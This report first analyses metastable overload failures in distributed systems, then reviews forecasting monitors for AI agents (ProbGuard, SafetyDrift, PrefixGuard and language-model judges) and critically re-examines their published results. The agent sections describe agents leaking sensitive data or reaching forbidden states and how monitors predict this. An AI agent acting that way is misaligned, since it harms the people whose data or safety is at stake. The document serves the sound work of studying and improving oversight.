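Eigenvalues and recovery times are tools for the design stage. Computing them requires known service rates, timeouts and retry rules, and took a few hours for the largest examples. Alvaro and colleagues use them to choose which load tests to run, since setting up one test can take a day or more. In the companion paper *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues consider testing infeasible until engineers have narrowed down the possible settings. The team fitted the chain to a simulator and did not try it as an alarm on a production system, so its recall and false alarm rate are unknown.

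A monitor on a running system can, however, track two simpler quantities that matter in the model. One is the expected wait, the queue length divided by the number of requests the server completes per second. An alarm has to go off well before this wait reaches the clients' timeout.

The other is amplification, the number of all attempts divided by the number of first attempts. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derive a boundary beyond which a system stays overloaded even if the trigger disappears. When retries are the only thing sustaining the overload, it simplifies to

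amplification × normal load ≥ normal capacity.

In the talk that accompanied the paper, Huang and colleagues give the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background work cuts its capacity to 600, and retries then double the load to 1,400. When the background work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the server stays overloaded because retries keep the load at 1,400.

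The closer a system runs to its capacity, the fewer retries it takes. For a server that handles 10 requests a second, the boundary lies here:

| Normal load per second | Retries per 100 first attempts that sustain the overload |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100 |
| 7 | 43 |
| 9 | 11 |
| 9.5 | 5 |

A fixed alarm at 20 retries per 100 first attempts would be early for the server in the second row and far too late for the one in the last row.

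Huang and colleagues also give a load below which a metastable failure cannot happen, equal to the capacity divided by the greatest possible amplification. For the server with three retries, this is 10/4 = 2.5 requests a second, a quarter of its capacity. They point out that operators choose to run in the vulnerable range because it is much more efficient. For example, if a database can answer 300 requests a second and a cache answers 90% of requests from memory, the service can handle 3,000. But if the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. Huang and colleagues therefore advise engineers to monitor the overload itself and take drastic measures before it reaches the boundary.

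### Components that destabilise one another

Queue lengths and retry counts measure the symptoms of a storm, but Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that the cause is how components interact. They measure each component's distance from a good state, defined so that the component's own actions never increase it. For a server, this distance is the number of requests beyond what it can process in one step. For the clients' software, it is the number of unanswered requests above a normal level.

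A server and its clients' software can each recover from a shock if the other behaves well, but each one's recovery can also hold the other back. The clients send retries, which lengthen the server's queue. Some of these retries repeat requests the server has already answered, and answering them again doesn't shorten the list of unanswered requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such a cycle a metastable fault. They prove that a system without one cannot have a metastable failure, provided its components fit their definitions. A system with one may still run safely, depending on the order in which its components act. In their simulation, the server processed up to 35 requests per step and the clients sent 30, retrying every four steps. One surge in load passed harmlessly, but another started a collapse that continued after the surge ended.

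Because order matters, they object to Markov chains like the one Alvaro and colleagues use, which record how many requests are waiting but not which ones. A server that answers 90 requests satisfies 90 clients if they are all first attempts, but may satisfy none if they are outdated retries. They base this objection on their experience with incidents. However, Alvaro and colleagues' adjusted chain closely reproduced the average queue in their simulator, so the missing detail may not matter much for a single server.

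Farahbakhsh and colleagues' second example comes from an internal report on an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called the cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers, or workers, active. The failure went as follows:

1. Some workers crashed, and the remaining ones became overloaded.
2. The overloaded workers failed to send heartbeats, the regular signals that show a worker is running.
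3. The manager assumed they had crashed, ordered them to sleep and woke idle workers to replace them.
4. Workers fall asleep at once but take a while to wake, so even fewer of them now shared the load.
5. The replacements woke into the same overload and missed their own heartbeats.

The number of active workers kept rising and falling even after the crashed workers had recovered. A monitor that tracks only latency and throughput could miss this pattern. The overloaded workers presumably slowed some requests, but the readings would have improved with each swing. If latency is high one minute and normal the next, a rule that requires three bad minutes in a row never raises an alarm. A monitor could instead count how often workers change state, since frequent changes would be unusual at any average load.

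Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose delaying each order to sleep by longer than the time a worker takes to wake plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10 seconds, the manager waits more than 70 seconds. By then the replacements are running and the overload has ended, so the manager does not put more workers to sleep. They prove that this design recovers, assuming that all crashed workers eventually return and that the overload ends as soon as enough workers are active. The second assumption is optimistic for workers that still have a long queue to clear.

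### A survey of public incident reports

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures, which are overloads that outlast their trigger. They found 21 and added one from Twitter, where some of them worked. The 22 failures occurred at 11 organisations, with four each at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at AWS in the preceding decade.

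The listed outages lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days, most commonly four to ten hours. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration changes, and hidden bugs helped trigger about 45% of them, and load spikes about 35%. Retries sustained more than half of the outages.

The overload at Twitter kept itself going without retries. During a load test on a busy day, a growing queue filled the memory of a core service. The service then spent more time on garbage collection (freeing memory that a program no longer needs), which slowed its work and lengthened the queue further. Engineers reduced the load three times. The success rate stopped falling, but it stayed below its target for many minutes until the service restarted. A monitor based on a fixed capacity would have underestimated the danger, because the capacity was shrinking.

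The survey cannot show how often metastable failures occur. Companies publish reports mainly about severe incidents, and many reports omit details. The researchers also had to rely on their own judgement, and they marked some cases as only plausible. The survey leaves out overloads that ended by themselves, and an engineer would need those cases to estimate a monitor's false alarm rate.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

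At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025, a timing error in AWS's software removed every network address for the DynamoDB database service in its North Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Snapchat and Venmo among the services that users could not reach. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains why parts of AWS were still failing the next afternoon, even though engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

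One program that depends on DynamoDB manages the physical servers that run AWS customers' virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and must check the server every few minutes to keep the lease. While DynamoDB was unreachable, these checks failed and leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running normally, but AWS could not start new ones on servers without a lease.

When DynamoDB came back, the program began to renew the leases, but there were so many that renewals timed out before it could complete them. It queued them again and made no progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the repeated attempts kept the program overloaded after the trigger was gone.

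Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, they throttled incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines running the program, which emptied its queues. By 5:28 a.m. the program had leases on all the servers again. Removing the trigger had taken 2 hours 37 minutes, and ending the overload took another 3 hours 3 minutes.

A monitor might have predicted this collapse while DynamoDB was still down. The leases expired over more than two and a half hours, and each one added to the work that would start at 2:25 a.m. The monitor could have compared the time needed to renew them all with the time before a renewal timed out, and engineers could then have planned to renew them in batches. AWS gives no figures for either time, so outsiders cannot tell how early the warning would have come. The company has since announced tests of this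 recovery process and, in a related system, a limit on incoming work based on queue length.

### Retry budgets, load shedding and circuit breakers

Three common defences break the cycle at different points. The thresholds in the following examples are illustrative.

A retry budget limits retries as a share of total traffic. Limiting the number per request is less effective, because even one retry per request can double the load when every request fails. The client's software works as follows:

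1. It counts the first attempts of the past minute.
2. When a request fails, it checks whether retries in that minute are below 4% of the count.
3. If they are, it sends the request again. Otherwise, it reports the failure to the user.

In Alvaro and colleagues' example, a 4% retry budget keeps the normal load below 9.5 × 1.04 = 9.88 attempts a second, just within capacity. A 10% budget would allow 10.45, which exceeds capacity. The 4% budget leaves so little spare capacity that a full queue of 100 could take 14 minutes to drain.

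Clients can also wait longer before each further retry (exponential backoff). This eliminates the failure in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' example, but they prefer to have the server answer first attempts before retries, because that avoids the extra waiting. With a load of 9.5 requests a second and a capacity of 10, the server would then answer new requests promptly and have room for 0.5 old requests a second.

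Load shedding takes place at the server:

1. The server estimates how long a new request would have to wait.
2. If the answer is more than seven seconds, it rejects the request immediately, which takes much less work than processing it.
3. It accepts requests again when the wait has fallen.

At 10 requests a second, this keeps the queue at 70 or below, where only about 2% of requests would time out. Rejected clients have to wait before they try again, or handling the rejections adds too much load. Of the three defences, load shedding has the most evidence from real incidents. Engineers used it in more than half of the incidents in Huang and colleagues' survey, but they often didn't know how far to reduce the load, which prolonged the outages. During the October 2025 outage, AWS held back background tasks so that its Lambda service could answer users who were waiting for a reply. Once the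 system had stabilised, engineers gradually lifted the limits on starting virtual machines over almost two and a half hours.

Shedding load by rejecting requests is safe only if the sender can keep the rejected request. A shop can ask a customer to try again, but a sensor without storage loses its reading if the server rejects it. A system that handles both should reject customers' requests first.

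A circuit breaker is a piece of software between a client and a server. The terms come from electrical switches, in which a closed circuit lets current through:

1. While the breaker is closed, it passes requests on and counts failures.
2. If half of the last 20 requests fail, it opens. For the next 30 seconds, it rejects every request without contacting the server.
3. It then becomes half-open and lets a few requests through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens for another 30 seconds.

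If every client's breaker opened during the retry storm, the server would clear its queue of 100 in ten seconds. But if all the breakers closed together, the postponed requests could arrive as a new spike, so designers vary the waiting time from client to client. A breaker that opens on a false alarm causes an outage for as long as it stays open.

### Gray failure and misleading health checks

An automatic defence depends on the signal that triggers it. In a gray failure, a component fails for its users while the monitor's own tests still succeed. During the retry storm, for example, most clients get no answer in time, but a health check that only tests whether the server is running can still get a prompt reply from a separate part of the program. Throughput also looks normal, because the server still completes 10 requests a second. A watchdog timer, which restarts a program that stops signalling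 that it is running, would not be triggered either.

Hardware can fail in the same way. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) describes how a connection between a processor and a graphics card can drop from its normal 32 billion transfers a second to 2.5 billion without reporting an error. A check that the connection is up would still pass, so a monitor has to measure the actual speed to detect the fault. The paper promotes Borrill's own network technology, but this example does not depend on it.

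Monitors can catch many gray failures by measuring what users experience. Test requests should join the same queue as real requests and have the same timeout. The monitor should also count goodput, the number of answers that arrive in time to be useful, rather than all completed work. In the retry storm, goodput falls to almost zero while throughput stays at 10 a second.

Health checks can also fail when the component is healthy, as they did later in the AWS outage. New virtual machines went into service before their network settings had reached them, so checks on working load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, alternately failed and passed. AWS's software repeatedly took the load balancers out of service and put them back. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the software then withdrew even more capacity. Customers had connection errors from 5:30 a.m., and AWS's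 monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic withdrawal, which brought the healthy load balancers back and ended the errors. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

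## Forecasting an AI agent's violations from its actions so far

A monitor can measure overload as it builds up in a queue. With an AI agent, there is often no such quantity to measure, because the danger lies in the combination of actions the agent has already taken. The monitors ProbGuard, SafetyDrift and PrefixGuard forecast failures from this history. They need only a record of the agent's actions and the results, whereas BRT-Align has to read the language model's internal numbers.

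### What a check on single actions misses

Suppose an agent emails a file called summary.csv to a client. The email is harmless if the agent built the file from a public price list, but it is a leak if the agent used other clients' tax records. A monitor that examines only the send command receives the same input in both cases, so it must allow both emails or block both. The cases differ several steps earlier, when the agent opens either the price list or the tax records. Blocking access to the tax records would often be wrong too, since the agent may need them for an internal report.

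*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses the term "safety drift" for harm that builds up over individually safe steps. *Pro²Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives a physical example of a household robot that picks up a metal knife, puts it in a microwave and switches the microwave on.

A rule that considers earlier steps can sometimes prevent a violation by blocking the last step. A forecast is more useful when the last step leaves no time to react, as when a car is about to hit an obstacle, or when stopping that late would leave a job half done.

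### How ProbGuard calculates the risk

Wang and Sun first posted their method in 2025 as Pro²Guard. The version for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference, calls it ProbGuard. It works in four steps:

1. The developers run the agent many times and record the traces.
2. They reduce each moment to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates. For a rule about metal in microwaves, the predicates might be "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Two predicates give four possible states, and the monitor ignores everything else.
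3. Software counts how often each state follows each other state and turns the counts into a Markov chain.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the present state and calculates the probability that the agent will never reach the forbidden one. If this probability is below a threshold θ, it raises an alarm.

The probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is

(*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*),

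where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *j* followed *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of moves out of *i*, and *k* is the number of states that can follow *i*. Suppose the agent left a state 28 times, two states can follow it, and the dangerous one followed 3 times. The estimate is 4/30, or 13%. If the dangerous state had never followed, the estimate would be 1/30 instead of zero. The added ones keep the monitor from treating an event as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet.

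In the fork example, the chance of eventually running the microwave with the fork inside is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in the microwave, so the probability of staying safe falls from 0.96 to 0.66. With θ at 0.95, the monitor raises no alarm at the start but raises one once the fork is in the microwave, two steps before the dangerous state.

Some rules set a deadline, such as requiring a car to stop within ten seconds of meeting a yellow light. ProbGuard handles such a rule by adding a countdown to the state. The yellow light starts the countdown, stopping the car cancels it, and if it runs out, the chain enters an absorbing violation state. The monitor can then calculate the risk of missing the deadline as it would the risk of reaching any other forbidden state.

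The forecast depends on the choice of predicates. If the risk depends on an earlier event that no predicate records, the chain treats dangerous and harmless runs as the same. Wang and Sun name this as a main threat to their results.

### Lead times in simulated driving

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten control rules. Apollo does not use a language model, so the experiment does not test the forecasting method on language-model agents. They recorded 30 runs for each of seven scenarios to build the Markov chains, then measured how long before each violation the first alarm came. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

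| Scenario and rule broken | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2. Stop for a red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| 4. Stop for a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| 5. Stop for a red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
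| 7. Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| False alarm rate on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The introduction to the 2025 version reports warnings of 0.77 to 38.66 seconds, the range in the last column. The 38.66-second warning comes from a setting at which the monitor also flagged every safe run, so an alarm that went off at the start of every run would do at least as well.

At θ = 0.3, where there were no false alarms, the longest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation and the median was 6.22 seconds. Three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. One of these was one of the two collision warnings, and it came 0.34 seconds ahead, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels less than five metres.

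Even the 15.84-second lead time is hard to interpret. The rule gives the car ten seconds to stop, so the alarm came more than five seconds before the countdown began, and it came at the same moment at all three thresholds. This would also happen if the estimate was already below 0.3 when the run started, and the lead time would then mostly reflect the length of the scenario. The researchers measured false alarms in six kinds of safe situation, such as lane changes and pedestrian crossings. The descriptions suggest that these differ from the seven scenarios in the table. If so, the monitor may be distinguishing dangerous situations from easy ones rather than bad runs from good runs of the same situation.

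REDriver, an older forecasting method, measures how close the car is to breaking a rule in physical units such as metres. It matched the 15.84-second warning at its strictest setting, but never warned of a collision more than 1.71 seconds ahead. Wang and Sun give no false alarm rates for REDriver, so the comparison does not show which method warns earlier at the same false alarm rate.

Thirty runs are too few for precise probabilities. In scenario 3, the chain's estimated collision risk was 47.15% for a slow car with nobody ahead and 56.78% when another road user had priority. If each run counts once, the standard error of such an estimate is about nine percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. Formulas for the number of runs needed to get within ten percentage points of the true risk with 95% confidence give 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving chains and 530 to about 100,000 for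 household tasks. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they used far fewer, and say they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful with realistic amounts of data.

A later survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), recommends this kind of monitoring where violations are severe and irreversible. It cites the accuracy guarantees and the 15.84-second warning, which it considers long enough for a human supervisor to intervene. But the guarantees do not cover models built from 30 runs, and that warning time was the best of seven results.

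### Halting or re-prompting household agents

In the household experiment, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, controlled a simulated robot in tasks from SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks for testing safety. When ProbGuard raised an alarm, it either halted the task or re-prompted the agent, adding a warning to its instructions and letting it choose again. The warning included the rule at risk, the present state and the evidence for the prediction.

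| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 21.9% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |

The last column assumes that no run was both unsafe and completed, which fits the first row. The 2025 abstract reports that re-prompting maintained up to 80.4% task completion, but this figure is relative to the unmonitored rate. The agent completed 47.7% of its tasks with re-prompting, which is 80.4% of the 59.4% it completed without monitoring.

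Halting can only end a run early, so the table can be used to estimate roughly what share of each kind of run the monitor stopped. At θ = 0.9, it stopped 94% of the runs that would have become unsafe and 82% of those that would have finished safely. At 0.7 the figures are 87% and 66%, at 0.5 they are 47% and 31%, and at 0.3 they are 28% and 18%. These percentages are this report's calculations from the published averages, and they assume that the runs would otherwise have turned out as they did without a monitor. A monitor that stopped runs at random would stop equal shares of both kinds. ProbGuard stopped a larger share of the unsafe runs at every threshold, but the gap was never more than about 21 percentage points.

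If someone can easily repair the damage from a failure, re-prompting is better than halting because the agent completes more than four times as many tasks at the same threshold. If the damage is irreversible, halting is better because it leaves about a fifth as many unsafe runs, as long as the agent can stop safely. Stopping is unsafe when it leaves a hazard in place, such as when a robot halts beside a lit stove without turning it off.

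ProbGuard is fast enough for either response. The risk calculation takes 430 milliseconds on average, but ProbGuard can do it in advance for every state. Checking a step then takes 5 to 28 milliseconds for models with up to 16 states. The number of possible states doubles with each added predicate, so the method is practical only if a few predicates are enough to describe the danger.

### SafetyDrift's three-part state

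SafetyDrift also uses a Markov chain, but its state is a summary of what the agent has done so far. It has three parts:

- **Data exposure:** the most sensitive data the agent has read (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials, such as passwords).
- **Tool escalation:** the most powerful tool it has used (reading, writing files, running code or using the network).
- **Reversibility:** whether its actions can be undone (fully, partially or not at all).

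The first two parts of the state can only rise during a run. For example, an agent that has read a password file stays at the highest data level for the rest of the run, so the current state reflects the relevant history. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels.

| Level | Typical combinations |
|---|---|
| VIOLATED | Sensitive data or credentials, network use and an irreversible action |
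| CRITICAL | Sensitive data and network use, or credentials and running code |
| ELEVATED | Credentials alone, or sensitive data and running code |
| MILD | Sensitive data alone, or internal data and writing files |
| SAFE | Everything else |

An agent that reads a file of customer complaints moves from SAFE to MILD. Saving a summary leaves it at MILD. Emailing the summary takes it straight to VIOLATED, because the agent has now read sensitive data, used the network and done something it cannot undo.

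The rules apply to tools and files and do not check what a message contains. If the agent removed every customer's name before sending the summary, SafetyDrift would still record a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. The way the state changes could also produce false violations, because reversibility follows the latest action while the other two parts stay at the highest level they have reached. An agent that emails a harmless agenda, then reads a sensitive file, then permanently deletes a temporary file would count as VIOLATED, although it sent no sensitive data.

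### A five-step forecast from the printed matrix

Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet worked on 40 tasks in a simulated office. They used 285 of the runs to estimate the chance of moving from each risk level to every other level in one step.

| From | SAFE | MILD | ELEVATED | CRITICAL | VIOLATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
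| MILD | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ELEVATED | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| CRITICAL | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| VIOLATED | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

To forecast several steps ahead, the monitor applies the matrix repeatedly. An agent at MILD has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step. By the second step, two more routes are open. The agent can stay at MILD and then violate (0.74 × 0.13), or move to ELEVATED and then violate (0.13 × 0.07). The total is

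0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235.

Repeating the calculation gives the full forecast:

| Steps ahead | MILD | ELEVATED | CRITICAL | VIOLATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| 2 | 55% | 20% | 2% | 24% |
| 3 | 41% | 23% | 4% | 32% |
| 4 | 30% | 24% | 6% | 39% |
| 5 | 22% | 24% | 9% | 45% |

The paper's figure for five steps is 46.3%. The difference probably comes from rounding in the printed matrix.

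The same calculation for an agent at CRITICAL gives 1 − 0.93⁵, or 30%, so the predicted risk is lower at CRITICAL than at MILD. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that MILD states occurred mostly in communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, while CRITICAL states occurred in every kind of task. The level therefore partly indicates which task the agent is doing, so they fitted a separate matrix for each of four task categories.

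They also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised forever. This follows from the chain's design, in which VIOLATED is the only state an agent can never leave and there is no state for a finished task. By the printed matrix, an agent that starts at SAFE takes about 14 steps on average to reach a violation, but the average run ended after 8.3 steps, and 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. The researchers note that agents in practice finish their tasks and stop, so the forecast over a limited number of steps matters more. ProbGuard's chain for the fork and microwave avoids this problem by including a state for finished tasks.

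### A looser "point of no return"

Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a point of no return if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. In communication tasks, this chance is 85.1% from the MILD state and 96.9% from the ELEVATED state. In data-handling tasks, it is 56% to 67% from every state. In system administration and debugging, it is always below 5%.

These figures describe what happens if nobody intervenes. A state that meets the definition has probably crossed the first of the two boundaries but not the second, which is the point of no return. An agent that has read a customer file and is about to write an email can still be stopped with certainty, and the leak becomes unavoidable only when the email is sent. Applying the phrase "point of no return" to these earlier states makes the result sound worse than it is, because they are the states in which an alarm is most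 useful.

### Testing SafetyDrift's headline result

On 72 test runs, SafetyDrift's monitor detected 94.7% of violations with a false alarm rate of 11.8%. The first alarm came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. These figures look strong, but the kind of task alone predicts a violation almost as well. The paper gives the following counts for all 357 runs:

| Category | Runs | Violations | Safe runs |
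|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

A monitor that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling task, but no tasks of the other two kinds, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8% recall) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (an 11.7% false alarm rate). Both percentages were calculated for this report from the paper's category counts.

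The match may be even closer on the test runs. The researchers kept the same mix of categories and outcomes in the training and test sets, so the test set should contain about 20 violations from communication tasks, 16 from data handling and 2 from the technical categories. About 4 of its 34 safe runs should come from data handling. The rule based on categories would then catch 36 of 38 violations and flag 4 of 34 safe runs, which is exactly 94.7% and 11.8%.

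The forecasts for each category also suggest that the category decides the outcome. At the threshold the researchers recommend, about 0.4 to 0.5, the monitor would never raise an alarm in technical tasks, where the risk stays below 5%, and would always raise one in data handling, where it stays above 50%. A more complex version of the monitor that also uses the previous state gave identical results on the test set, which fits the same explanation.

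The history of a run may still help the monitor decide when to raise the alarm. To show that the history also helps predict whether a violation will happen, researchers would have to test the monitor within one category. Data handling is the obvious choice, with 80 violations and 20 safe runs. If the test set has the expected mix, it contains four safe data-handling runs, and these could be the monitor's four false alarms. In that case, the monitor did not separate violations from safe runs in this category at all.

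The monitor also appears not to have been tested on new tasks. The agent attempted each task between 5 and 10 times, and as far as the researchers' description shows, they did not keep attempts at the same task together when they split the runs between training and testing. A second model, Claude Haiku, had similar violation rates, but over only 19 runs.

### PrefixGuard: learning from final outcomes

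ProbGuard and SafetyDrift need people to write predicates or risk rules. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, May 2026, revised September 2026) avoids this by learning from whether each run succeeded. It trains on complete runs from four benchmarks, each with a program that checks whether the agent finished its task.

| Benchmark | Agent's work | Runs | Different tasks | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
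| WebArena | Using websites | 6,047 | 812 | 22.4% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer dialogue with tools | 10,832 | 392 | 66.3% |
| SkillsBench | Coding | 10,951 | 89 | 27.5% |
| TerminalBench | Typing commands | 34,397 | 89 | 32.2% |

The outcome of a run becomes a label for each of its steps. With a horizon of three steps, the monitor learns to give a high score when the run will fail and at most three remain. With an unlimited horizon, it learns to give a high score at every step of a run that will fail.

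The monitor processes each new step as follows:

1. A small program converts the raw log entry into fixed fields, such as the action, the tool, the result and the status. A language model writes this program once for each benchmark, before training.
2. A neural network assigns the step to one of a limited set of event types, which it has learned during training.
3. A recurrent network, which reads the events one at a time and keeps a running memory of them, updates its memory and produces a risk score.

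No language model runs during monitoring, so each check takes little compute. Conformal calibration on held-out successful runs sets the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs should cause a false alarm.

PrefixGuard learns to predict task failure, which is different from irreversible harm. An agent that gives up on a coding problem counts as a failure even though it has damaged nothing. PrefixGuard also learns to treat runs as safe when the agent completes its task but leaks a password on the way. To warn of irreversible harm, the method would need training runs labeled for that harm, and those labels are much harder to collect than test scores.

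### Recall and lead over 24 settings

The September version covers 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. Averaged over the horizons, recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. An alarm counts if it comes before the last step, so some of these alarms came one step before the end. The false alarm rate sometimes exceeded the 10% target. On τ²-Bench, it did so for all 18 trained models and averaged 13.1% in the worst setting.

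Huang and colleagues measure the lead as the share of the run that remains at the first alarm, and count a missed failure as zero. This avoids the flaw in Falcon's lead times, which leave out missed failures. The next table compares PrefixGuard at the unlimited horizon with two simpler methods. The first is another recurrent network, whose only inputs are each tool's name and status. The second uses principal component analysis (PCA) to measure how much the agent's mix of events differs from that of successful runs.

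| Benchmark | PrefixGuard: recall, lead | Simpler network: recall, lead | PCA: recall, lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 66%, 40% | 35%, 12% | 41%, 3% |
| τ²-Bench | 88%, 55% | 75%, 16% | 100%, 8% |
| SkillsBench | 70%, 56% | 90%, 12% | 100%, 6% |
| TerminalBench | 88%, 62% | 99%, 13% | 100%, 4% |

PrefixGuard warns much earlier, but PCA catches every failure on three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, where runs average 37 steps, 4% of a run is one or two steps. PCA might work better for software that can stop an agent immediately, while a person who needs ten minutes to look at the trace would need PrefixGuard.

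PrefixGuard's advantage is less consistent at the three-step horizon. On TerminalBench, its lead was still 22%, compared with 4% for PCA. On SkillsBench, PCA did better on both measures, with a recall of 100% against PrefixGuard's 74% and a lead of 6.3% against 5.9%.

The long lead times may also be partly due to familiar tasks, since every task in the test set also occurs in the training set. TerminalBench has about 270 training runs for each task. If agents nearly always fail a task, a monitor that merely recognises it can raise an alarm at the first step and cause few false alarms. The same doubt applies to SafetyDrift's categories. Huang and colleagues did not test PrefixGuard on unseen tasks or agents, so the results don't show how well it would work for a company whose agents do something new each day.

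### Does the order of events matter?

The September version compares the recurrent network with simpler predictors by average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that summarises precision across all thresholds. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of cases that are positive.

Using an agent's earlier events clearly improves the forecast. Given the same learned events, a network that used earlier ones as well as the latest beat a network that used only the latest in 21 of the 24 settings. The order of the steps seems to matter less. A third network averaged the text features of all the steps so far, which discards their order, and PrefixGuard beat it in only 9 settings. PrefixGuard did poorly partly because it reduces each step to an event type. A recurrent network with the same text features as the averaging network did only slightly better, beating the averaging network in 11 of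 the 24 settings by the published averages. Keeping the order helped most when the horizon was short.

This fits the earlier example of the leaked file. The monitor has to track whether the agent has opened the tax records, but it may not matter how many steps ago that happened.

Huang and colleagues also convert the recurrent network into a finite automaton, a diagram with a limited number of states, each with a fixed risk. An engineer can inspect the diagram to see which events led to an alarm. The conversion merges histories that ended in failure about equally often and whose continuations carry similar risks. At the three-step horizon, the automata had only 10 to 24 states on average but were less accurate than the network. On TerminalBench, average precision fell from 0.556 to 0.398.

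With so few states, the monitor also has few possible risk scores. If successful runs often pass through the state with the highest risk, the only threshold that keeps false alarms below 10% is one that no score can reach. Some of the WebArena automata never raised an alarm for this reason.

Every monitor that reads traces, however well it learns, is also limited because some failures leave no evidence until the end, for instance when an agent's program looks correct but fails a hidden test. In the May version, Huang and colleagues derive the best average precision a monitor can reach if only a share π of the moments shortly before a failure show any sign of trouble. If 7% of all moments fall shortly before a failure, as on TerminalBench, and half of those show a sign, the maximum is about 0.58. PrefixGuard's score of 0.557 therefore implies that at least 48% of these moments contain visible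 evidence. The true share may be higher, because a better monitor might find signs that PrefixGuard misses.

### Language models as judges

Two of the three teams compared a trained monitor with a language model that was shown the trace and asked whether something was going wrong. The trained monitor did better in both cases.

Dhodapkar and Pishori asked Claude Haiku at each step whether the agent's action was a safety violation. This judge detected 52.6% of violations, with a false alarm rate of 38.2%. Also showing it the last three actions raised detection to 57.9% and the false alarm rate to 47.1%. The extra context made the judge flag all runs more often, with little improvement in telling safe runs from unsafe ones. Each judgement took about 0.6 seconds, while SafetyDrift looks up its answer in under a microsecond.

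Huang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, the whole run so far and asked it for the probability that the run would fail within three steps. The table shows average precision.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.836 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.087 | 0.396 | 0.699 |
| SkillsBench | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| TerminalBench | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.556 |

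The judge was useful on τ²-Bench but no better than guessing on SkillsBench. In the May version, GPT-5.4-mini had similar scores.

Neither comparison is entirely fair to the judges. The trained monitors were trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled runs of the same tasks, while the judges were given no examples. DeepSeek also had to predict when a run would end, because a prediction of failure in five steps' time counted as wrong, whereas PrefixGuard had training data on how long such runs usually last. DeepSeek rated only 200 moments per benchmark, of which about 14 would be positive on TerminalBench, so its scores are imprecise. Its WebArena score is the same to three decimal places in both versions of the paper, although the team enlarged that dataset in between, so the score may come from the older data.

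The labelling rules in the SafetyDrift test count any email sent after the agent accesses a sensitive file as a violation, so a judge that correctly found no private data in the email would be marked wrong. Haiku also had to assess the current action, while SafetyDrift forecast the next few steps. The results show that an untrained judge forecasts poorly under these conditions, but not how a judge would perform if it were given examples or the task category, or asked about the future.

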